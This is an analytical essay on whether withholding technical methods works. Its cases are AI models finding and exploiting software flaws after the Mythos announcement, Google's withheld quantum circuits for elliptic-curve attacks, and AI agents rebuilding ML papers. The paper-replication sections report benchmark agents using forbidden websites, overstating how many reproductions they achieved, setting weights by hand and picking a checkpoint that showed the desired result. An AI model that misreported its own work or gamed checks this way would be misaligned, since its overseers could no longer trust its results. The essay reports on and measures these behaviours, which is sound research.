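The first test appeared within two days. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company AISLE took the functions (short sections of a program) containing two of the flaws and gave them to eight small or cheap models. Each model got a single request, with no tools and no ability to run code. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. One of the models uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The other flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, was subtler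 and much harder to recognise. One model explained it completely and another partly.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the patched version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE reran the test on both versions, with up to three runs per model. The seven models reported a flaw in all 20 runs on the original code but also in 13 of 19 runs on the patched code, and only one model was right every time.

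At that rate, a scan of 1,000 safe functions would produce nearly 700 false reports, and one real flaw would be hard to find among them. The rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because the patched function closely resembles the flawed one. But the perfect score on the original code means much less if most of the models would have reported a flaw either way.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (14 April 2026) describes a more realistic test. The company used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a free coding agent and told them which file to examine. The model divided the file into sections, then a separate agent searched each section and could consult the rest of the program. Vidoc ran each model three times on each of five pieces of software.

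| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (cryptography) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video processing) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means that the models produced useful leads without identifying the flaw. In wolfSSL, for example, the closest run correctly located a missing check but misstated what its absence allowed. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc Security did not report how many false alarms the agents raised in the other sections, so its figures do not show how much work a person would have needed to pick out the real flaw.

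### Recognising a flaw and discovering one

Critics objected that these models had been told where to look. Mythos Preview started with a whole program, while AISLE's models started with the right function and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Fort had acknowledged this and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully automatic search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, tested the objection by giving five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. None of them, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw in eight attempts each. Opus 4.6 had found both in every Vidoc run, which also started from the file. The results may differ because Vidoc divided the file into sections and had an agent search every one. If so, much of the success depends on how the search is organised,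 and Anthropic had described that organisation in outline.

AISLE replied with a test on whole programs. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple single-file scanner that sends every part of a program to a cheap model. AISLE ran it over the complete FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, with no hand-picked snippets, and it detected the FreeBSD flaw. Fort did not report that it found the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

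The reply shows that a cheap model can find at least the easier flaw without being told where it is. But AISLE knew that the flaw existed, which makes a search easier to judge. The blog clearbluejar repeated the scan with models on a local computer, which seemed to miss the flaw at first but found it on a second run. Somebody who did not already know about the flaw would have had less reason to try again, and would also have had to pick it out of 30 false positives. An extra checking stage reduced these to five, and because the flaw had been disclosed, the blog could confirm that this stage had kept it.

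Finding unannounced flaws is a better test of discovery. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) reports that a researcher used an open-source framework to replicate the Mythos findings and discover new flaws in widely used software. The researcher used Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the publicly downloadable GLM 5.1. Epoch AI also concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

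The restricted model, Mythos Preview, had a larger lead in building working exploits, which neither AISLE nor Vidoc attempted. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Withholding the model may have delayed others' access to this skill by some months. However, the version of GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym, which came fairly close, dates from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

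### What a flaw's location gives away

Security experts already assume that a program as large as an operating system contains undiscovered flaws, so announcing that one exists adds little. The flaw's location is the valuable information because it shortens the search. Wiener's argument is therefore much weaker here than it was for the atomic bomb.

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for just under $20,000 in total, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues stress that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Someone who already knows the flaw's location has that hindsight and could save up to 99.75% of the cost. The true saving is smaller, because the full search also produced several dozen other findings and a single run on the right file might fail. Vidoc's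 $30 limit for scanning a file with a public model suggests a similar price per run.

A partial description can reveal some of the withheld details. Anthropic described one unpatched flaw by the kind of program it was in, without naming the program. If only a few programs fit such a description, a reader can search all of them for the flaw.

A patch reveals almost exactly where a flaw is, because anyone can compare the old and new code. FreeBSD published its patch for the flaw in Anthropic's main example on 26 March 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, the security firm Calif.io published a working exploit made with Opus 4.6 three days later, on 29 March. Carlini and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance for this, whereas Mythos Preview had not.

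Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the accompanying reports or tests. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which the public could use with safety filters, built two when the researchers switched the filters off. For 21 Windows patches, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview built eight exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. Such work used to take experts days or weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

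### Why a short delay helps when a patch is coming

Before a patch exists, users can do little about a flaw except switch the software off, so publishing its location helps attackers far more than defenders. Once the patch is out, users can install it and the details become much less dangerous, so withholding them only has to work for a limited time. No patch, however, would make Fang and colleagues' prompt harmless.

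The main risk in waiting is that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1% a week. The risk is then about 4% over four weeks and about 18% over the full 135 days. Immediate publication would let attackers start at once, and with current models they might need only hours or days. If better models raised the weekly chance to 10%, the risk of waiting would be 34% over four weeks and 87% over 135 days. On these assumptions, a short delay can still be worthwhile when attackers have good tools, but a long one loses most of its value.

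Developers may not be able to keep the delay short. According to Help Net Security, by 22 May they had received 1,596 reports of flaws that Mythos Preview had found and had fixed 97. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings. Until those people catch up, anyone who runs a good enough model on the same code could find the remaining flaws.

The protection can also end before users receive the patch. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, and the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied had been visible for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Keeping the written report secret during those 19 days would not have stopped a model that needed only the changed code. Mozilla has since begun releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of the devices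 it manages. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update.

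## Google's quantum circuits for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography: withheld and rebuilt in 2026

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. It withheld the design for fear of misuse and published a mathematical proof that it had one. Two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a complete design that was about as good. Google's team had published the key technique in a paper the previous October.

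Few cases test withholding as directly as this one. Google withheld the circuits over concerns about misuse, outsiders had exact figures to aim for, and Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, confirmed that the reconstruction matched.

### What the circuits do

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments, web traffic, encrypted messages and electronic passports. A user's private key is a very large secret number. Software computes the public key, a point on a curve, by adding a fixed starting point to itself that number of times, using a special rule for adding points. This is quick, but recovering the private key from the public key would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. Anyone who recovered the private key could sign payments as its owner.

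A quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994. The computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and changes them with basic operations called gates. A circuit is a fixed sequence of gates. The attack consists mostly of point additions. Processing a 256-bit key one bit at a time would take 512 of them. Handling 16 bits at a time with lookup tables cuts this to 32, and known shortcuts remove another four. Each of Google's withheld circuits performs one of the remaining 28 additions.

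The number of qubits determines how big the machine has to be. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit only if two others are both 1 and take a lot of resources to carry out reliably.

No present machine can run the attack. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so each reliable "logical" qubit has to combine hundreds of them. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the paper behind Google's announcement, estimated that a machine with just under 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes if it had done the first half of the calculation in advance. IonQ, which builds quantum computers, has modelled a slower attack that needs 20,000 qubits and just under 26 days. The blogger Alvy (2026), in *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía*,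 compared the keys that quantum hardware had broken by April to toy locks.

### What Google proved

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example. Someone feeds two secret numbers into a program that adds them, and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

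In Google's proof the secret input was the circuit. The program simulated it on 9,024 pairs of points, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can do this because point addition, unlike the rest of Shor's algorithm, is a calculation on definite numbers. To stop anyone from picking easy test cases, the program derived them from the circuit itself. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most

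0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

which is effectively zero. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a 1% error rate, so the circuit did not have to be perfect.

Google proved that it had two circuits, one with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the other with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The cost of the whole attack follows from a formula in the paper, where 3 × 2¹⁶ is the cost of the table lookups in each addition:

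28 × (gates per addition + 3 × 2¹⁶)

For the second circuit, this gives about 64 million gates, which Google rounded up to 70 million. The best previous design with a comparable gate count needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits.

The proof is stronger evidence than the hashes Anthropic published for its undisclosed software flaws, but it also revealed more. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that it showed the general type of circuit and the use of lookup tables, and argued that any expert would have assumed both. They also disclosed how they cleared temporary values from memory, another standard method, and that the number of qubits grows to roughly four and a half times the key length.

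### Why Google withheld the design

Google's researchers had always published such circuits in full, including their record-setting ones for breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalled finding the new point addition about a year before his post of 1 June and expecting to publish it as usual. This time he met objections, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. He thought it possible, though not likely, that a machine able to run the attack would exist within years. If it did, some organisations, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and the design might help attackers more than defenders.

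The paper presented the compromise as a version of the delayed disclosure used for software flaws. The fix is post-quantum cryptography, which quantum computers are not expected to break. Switching to it takes years, and a cryptocurrency's users must first agree to do it. Owners and developers might delay if they overestimated the resources an attack requires, so they needed to know how close the threat was, but they did not need the circuit itself.

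Google published a proof with its estimates because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and Babbush and colleagues worried that an unsupported claim could itself work as an attack by spreading fear. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in the announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to adopt the same method.

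### A forged proof that revealed no circuit

Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's. It reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking program accepted it.

The firm had exploited bugs in the program that Google used to simulate the circuit and count its gates, rather than making a better circuit. One bug let the firm disguise Toffoli gates so that the program performed them without counting them. Another allowed operations that erase information, which a real quantum circuit cannot do. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum computer could have run it. Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits said Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

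The forgery is a reason for care with such proofs, since readers have to trust the software that checks the secret as well as the mathematics. It did not expose the secret, but the firm's engineer, a newcomer, had to learn the literature on point addition to build the fake. Within two weeks, the engineer had used published work to narrow the search to one step, division. It is the most resource-intensive step, and earlier designs used about 512 extra qubits to keep it reversible. A circuit as small as Google's had to avoid that somehow.

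### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June, 62 days after Google withheld its circuits, Schrottenloher (2026) published a full design and the code to build it in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Gidney congratulated him the same day on being the first to match Google's circuits.

The table compares the circuits for Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. Multiplying qubits by gates gives a rough measure of the total computing resources each circuit needs, since it combines the size of the machine with the time it has to run.

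| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | At most 1,175 | At most 2.70 million | 3.17 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |

By this measure, both of Schrottenloher's circuits use about 10% fewer resources than Google's. The true difference may be smaller, because Google proved only upper limits and its circuits may use somewhat less. Schrottenloher's testing was similar to Google's but not identical. He ran his circuits on 10,000 random inputs, and to save time his simulation replaced standard components, such as exact adders, with ordinary arithmetic instead of simulating every gate.

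In the commentary *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, the consultant Ivezic (2026) thought security teams had needed the open design in March, because with it they could inspect the circuits behind the estimates.

### The technique Google had already published

In October 2025 members of the same Google team had published a paper on decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. The algorithm needs some of the same arithmetic as an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, and the paper explained a new way to do that arithmetic in less memory. Gidney wrote that the team "knew that all anyone had to do" was read its earlier papers "and put two and two together".

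The circuit multiplies and divides by a number held in its qubits. This arithmetic is modular, so only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime matters. Circuits usually divide with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step.

Suppose the prime is 13 and the circuit holds the number 5. The circuit starts with the pair (13, 5). If the second number is even, the circuit halves it. If it is odd, the circuit puts the smaller number first, subtracts it from the larger, and halves the result. The pair becomes (5, 4), then (5, 2), (5, 1), (1, 2), (1, 1) and finally (1, 0). The circuit records which choice it made at each step.

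Undoing those steps leads from (1, 0) back to (13, 5). If the circuit starts from (y, 0), for any number y, undoing the same steps leads to (13y, 5y). Since 13y leaves no remainder on division by 13, the result is (0, 5y). By following its notes in reverse, the circuit has multiplied y by 5 with nothing harder than doubling, adding and swapping. Following the notes in the original order divides by 5.

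Older circuits kept two more full-length numbers in memory while the pair shrank, and then needed a separate multiplication. The newer method processes the pair first and then y. As the pair shrinks, it frees qubits that can hold the growing list of notes. The circuit ends by running the first stage backwards to clear the notes, because a quantum computer cannot simply delete them.

Schrottenloher credits both main ideas, recording the choices and replaying them on y, to the October paper. With them, his design needed roughly as many qubits as Google's, but more gates. He then reduced the gate count by comparing only the leading 40 to 50 bits, which is nearly always enough, and by exploiting how close Bitcoin's prime is to a power of two. Without that last shortcut, his smaller circuit needs about 3.6 million Toffoli gates instead of 2.4 million. As far as he knew, nobody had described these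 savings before. So the October paper provided the hardest idea, but matching the published gate count still took skill.

### AI agents and the ECDSA.Fail contest

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, announced that two of the company's students had used AI agents to replicate about 80% of Google's undisclosed result over a weekend, according to a news item carried by Coinlive. An undergraduate, Gautham Anant, had made existing circuits about twice as good, and an 18-year-old, Gajesh, had then closed most of the remaining gap with a cluster of agents. This is the company's own claim, and it is unclear from the news item what the 80% measures. If it means the circuit was 80% as good as Google's, measured by qubits multiplied by gates, that product would be about 3.7 billion.

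The company also opened a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, on 30 May. Entrants tried to lower the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates in a circuit for one point addition, and a program modelled on Google's test checked every entry. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people took part with their agents. The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion, 3.6 times Google's 2.99 billion. By 26 July the best score was 1.496 billion, from a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million Toffoli gates.

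That is half of Google's figure, but the contest task was easier. In the full attack, one of the two points comes from a table lookup that depends on the contents of qubits, so the circuit must hold that point in qubits too. The contest supplied it as ordinary data. Long and colleagues therefore built a version of the winning circuit that includes the lookup. The next table compares it with Google's and Schrottenloher's low-gate circuits, after adding the standard allowance for the lookup (16 qubits and 3 × 2¹⁶ gates) to those two circuits.

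| Circuit, including the lookup | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | At most 1,441 | At most 2.30 million | 3.31 billion |
| Schrottenloher, June | 1,462 | 2.06 million | 3.01 billion |
| ECDSA.Fail, July | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

The contest circuit needs about 40% fewer resources than Google's on this fairer basis, not 50%. The comparison is still rough because the contest row uses measurements of a lookup circuit that someone built, while the other two rows use an estimate. Entrants could also keep changing an irrelevant part of a circuit until they got a favourable set of test inputs. When Long and colleagues tried the adapted circuit on 100,000 fresh inputs, it failed on 0.19%, well below the 1% failure rate that Google's test was designed to rule out.

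The contest does not show that agents could have rebuilt Google's circuits from the announcement. Entrants could use any published design, and from the third day that included Schrottenloher's. While they kept the older division method, they got no lower than about 2,000 qubits. The best entries used Google's record-and-replay technique, and Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent had made the connection before Schrottenloher published it. This was hardly a fair trial, because the agents had only two days to make the connection, when few people had joined and literature-search tools were still crude.

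Once they had the technique, the agents were very good at improving it. Of 400 accepted changes, 244 mainly removed unnecessary operations or narrowed calculations to the bits that mattered, and only two replaced one algorithm with another. An automatic check makes this tedious work safe to delegate. In the organisers' follow-up paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) say that human research "remained essential" and that the agents' contribution cannot be isolated from the contest's records.

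Agents have since helped with larger ideas too. After 26 July, one team's agents combined two known methods into a new form of division, which lowered the contest score to 1.259 billion. In October, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models had found another new design for the division step. The same month, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described an 893-qubit point addition within Google's published limit on gates.

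### Gidney's three objections to announcing a secret

Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year, even without the October paper. He gave three reasons why announcing a result while hiding the method is likely to fail, and concluded that researchers "should just publish openly".

His first reason is that a publicised secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought such a secret could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest, which he describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper, supports this. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest report. But the contest had been open for only two days when Schrottenloher published, so it explains the later improvements but not the first reconstruction.

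The second is Wiener's existence-proof argument. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Knowing that a solution existed probably mattered less here than it did for the atomic bomb. The estimated cost of quantum attacks had been falling for a decade, so experts already expected further improvements, but they learned how large the next one was and that it could be achieved immediately.

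Gidney's third reason is coercion. If a proof shows that only one team knows a method, criminals or governments know whom to threaten. He applies this mainly to a world in which the necessary quantum computers already exist, so it didn't affect how long the secret lasted in 2026. In a milder version of the same problem, honest researchers could see from the names on Google's paper whose earlier work to read.

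All three are good reasons not to announce a result while keeping the method secret. Saying nothing would also avoid all three problems, so the argument for publishing the method has to depend on what defenders gain from the details and how little attackers gain.

### How much the announcement added to the earlier paper

Google kept the improvement to itself for about ten months before announcing it in March 2026. The technique was public for more than five of those months, but as far as anyone knows, nobody else applied it to elliptic curves until after the announcement, when someone did so within about two months.

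The announcement seems to have prompted that, but it could be partly coincidence. If the connection would have taken a year on average without any announcement, and was equally likely to come at any time, the chance of its coming in a particular two-month period would be about 15%. If the average wait was six months, the chance would be 28%.

Others were close. Schrottenloher and two colleagues had recently designed a circuit for the same attack with slightly fewer qubits than Google's but over a thousand times as many gates. He was probably among the few people who could have made the connection unprompted. According to Trail of Bits, a separate group led by Han Luo published a new way of saving memory in the division step only days after Google's announcement. That is too soon for the work to have been a response.

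Schrottenloher took the overall structure of the attack from Google's paper, where it was explicit, and reused its choice of 16-bit lookups. The published figures also gave him a target and a clue to the design. Google's two circuits differ by 250 qubits, almost enough to hold one more 256-bit number. The faster of Schrottenloher's two circuits needs extra working space for about one such number, and it uses 254 more qubits than the other. This suggested he had found much the same design.

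Most likely, the October paper supplied the method, and the announcement showed that the method was worth trying on this problem and how good the result should be. The announcement may have brought the reconstruction forward by some months. Schrottenloher does not say when he began or what prompted him, so this is a guess.

### Whether two months of secrecy could have helped

Moving to post-quantum cryptography takes much longer than patching software. Google plans to finish moving its own systems by 2029, and Long and colleagues cite US guidance that sets 2031 as the target for digital signatures in sensitive federal systems. The circuits would have had to stay secret for three to five years to protect these systems. Some bitcoins can never be moved to post-quantum cryptography. About 1.7 million sit in an old type of address that exposes the public key, and many of their owners have lost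 the private keys or abandoned the coins.

Withholding the circuits also delayed no attacker in March 2026, because using them required a machine with hundreds of thousands of physical qubits, which no one had. Any organisation that can build such a machine can probably also hire people to design the circuits, so withholding them would hinder it little. This agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that the strongest actors gain least from published code.

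Google's approach did achieve its other aim of giving cryptocurrency developers a credible estimate of the threat without releasing the circuits, and developers could check the estimate once Google fixed the bugs. The design itself was less useful to defenders. It mainly helped them see how much further the computing resources needed for an attack might fall. The contest soon showed that they could fall a good deal, which is a reason to replace the old cryptography sooner.

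Trail of Bits argued that embargoes normally end with full disclosure, which defenders also use, and that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for that disclosure. The firm added that withholding a method implies confidence that nobody else will find it.

The case for withholding the circuits would be stronger if a suitable quantum computer existed or was nearly finished. Saving a few hundred qubits might then let its owner attack at once instead of having to build a bigger machine, and even a two-month delay might let some users move their money. Gidney still does not recommend a proof in that case. He calls it "idiotic" to announce, once the machines exist, that only you know how to carry out such attacks with far fewer resources.

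## AI agents that rebuild methods from papers

In September 2026 researchers reported on four AI agents that had each tried to reproduce 100 machine-learning papers. The best success rate was 41% for papers with released code, data and weights, and 15% for papers with no released code. The researchers did not test the strongest public models. Some other tests give much higher figures, partly because their criteria for success are easier to meet.

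In these tests, researchers give an agent the text of a published paper but usually keep the code from it. This is closer to deliberate withholding than a study of papers whose authors carelessly left the code out. The agent writes programs, installs software, runs experiments and fixes errors until it decides it has finished or runs out of time. A grader, often another AI model, then compares the outcome with the original.

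### PaperBench and its easier version

In April 2025, OpenAI published an early test of this kind, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to list everything a complete replication would have to achieve. The lists contain 8,316 items in total, each graded pass or fail. Each paper's items form a tree in which a branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it. For example, if one experiment carries half of a paper's weight, an agent that scores 60% on that experiment and zero on everything else scores 30% for the paper.

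Some items cover whether the code correctly implements part of the method, others cover whether that part ran, and the rest cover whether its output matches the paper. To check what ran and what it produced, the researchers copied each agent's code to a clean machine and ran it there. This made it harder for an agent to get credit for results it had typed in rather than computed.

Agents could use the web, but not the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The researchers caught them using forbidden sites in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero. For each paper, the agents also got a note in which its authors clarified points the text left vague, help that most attempts to rebuild a method lack.

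The best agent in the main experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead for the first few hours, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Working without the code, the specialists still left more than half of the replication undone, although they had the paper, the authors' clarifications and permission to use AI assistants.

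Those models are now long out of date. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published these PaperBench scores for newer ones:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

According to a footnote, the scores come from PaperBench Code-Dev, an easier version that grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it or comparing its results with the paper's. The 93.0% is therefore not comparable with the 21.0% from 2025. A closer comparison is with o1, which scored 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, though Qwen used a different AI grader and agent program.

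Code that looks right can still crash or give the wrong answer. With the same agent program, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev but only 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated from paper to paper (0.48). The line that best fits o1's results is

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points

which would turn 93% into about 47%. This is not a forecast for Qwen3.8-Max, because the line describes a much older model that was bad at following through on its plans. But the distinction matters. Connor Leahy's code for rebuilding GPT-2 might have done well on a test like Code-Dev, yet the model it produced was far worse than the original.

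### RECLAIM: sorting papers by what their authors released

The September 2026 test scores agents only on their results. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. From each paper they picked one number to reproduce, taken from the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. For example, one paper reports 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images, and the agent had to run its own experiment and get within a set tolerance of that number.

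The agent received the paper, anything its authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. An AI grader traced every reported number back to the run that produced it. Its grades agreed fairly well with human grades of the same runs.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the released model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
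| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Write the code as well | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The other two agents used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Someone using those models to rebuild a method would probably do better, but the study cannot show by how much.

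Missing code seems to matter more than missing weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 41% to 12% on papers without code, a drop that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Its drop from 41% to 27% on papers without weights would arise by chance about 23% of the time. For the other three agents, success rates with and without weights were within nine percentage points of each other. Withholding weights mainly forces a rebuilder to pay for training, and the researchers paid for it here.

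The 15% should be compared with 41%, not 100%, because agents often failed even when they were given everything. For example, some measured the wrong file or could not install the software they needed on the researchers' machines. The true effect of missing code could also be smaller or larger than the table suggests. Salunkhe and colleagues did not remove any code themselves, and papers without released code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training.

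### Why failed attempts stopped with budget left

The agents that failed had used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so they did not fail for lack of computing power. On the 12 most demanding papers, which came with the full 96 hours, the four agents together used 6% of the allowance and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of those 63 runs, 38 were on papers without code. In another 46 runs, the agent carried out the wrong experiment. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they tended to check each rebuilt component against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it. Every agent in RECLAIM had the paper's numbers, but many did not use them.

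The agents' reports of success were also unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, fewer than the 27 the grader confirmed. In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, people used agents to test 2,226 papers. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers guarded against the same problem by telling their AI judge not to trust an agent's verdict on its own work and by rechecking every claim that a paper was wrong.

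Forcing agents to keep working does not always help. Most of the models in PaperBench also stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

Training agents to replicate papers may work better. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual results figures from 100 papers and gave agents an hour to reproduce each figure. They trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, to direct a coding agent that used the much larger GPT-5.5. Before training, this pairing did worse than every other agent they tried. After training, it scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone on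 papers from fields it had not trained on.

In one task, Faraday's coding agent could not get a network to learn, so it began to set the weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5 on its own took shortcuts, including choosing a saved version of the network that happened to show the right result. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds barely improved its scores, which suggests that good scientific habits are hard to add with a prompt. But the scores come from an AI judge whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

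### Recovering what a paper leaves out

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built on the idea that papers omit several kinds of tacit knowledge, each needing a different remedy. The categories come from Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the TEA laser.

The first is knowledge that authors assume readers have from earlier work, which a rebuilder can often recover from related papers' code. For example, a product recommender called PGL links similar products in a graph. Li and colleagues' system examined the code of papers that PGL cites and found two ways of building such a graph. It chose the one from a recommender called FREEDOM, and PGL's official code uses the same method.

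Other knowledge comes from practical experience, and an agent can acquire some of it by running the program. For example, a paper may not mention the order of an array's dimensions. If the agent guesses wrong, the program may crash or the model may fail to learn, and the error messages and training logs help the agent find the fault.

The last kind is a field's common practice, such as the usual range for a hyperparameter or the normal way to prepare data. The system learned it by reproducing groups of similar papers and noting what kept working. For instance, its notes on recommenders that use pictures and text came to include ways of normalising the graph, which means rescaling the strength of its links.

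Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 papers in three fields: recommendation, time series and learning from graphs. All the papers came out after 2025, which made it less likely that the underlying model had seen them in training. The researchers measured the gap between the rebuilt program's performance and that of the authors' own code:

gap = difference between the two scores ÷ the larger score

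If the original program scores 0.80 and the rebuilt one 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that does not run has a gap of 100%. The average gap was 10.04%, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system, and both systems used Claude Opus 4.5. The gap ranged from 3% for long-range forecasting to 25% for spotting anomalies in time series.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

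| Part removed | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparison with related papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Notes on common practice | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Filter that picks the most relevant related papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

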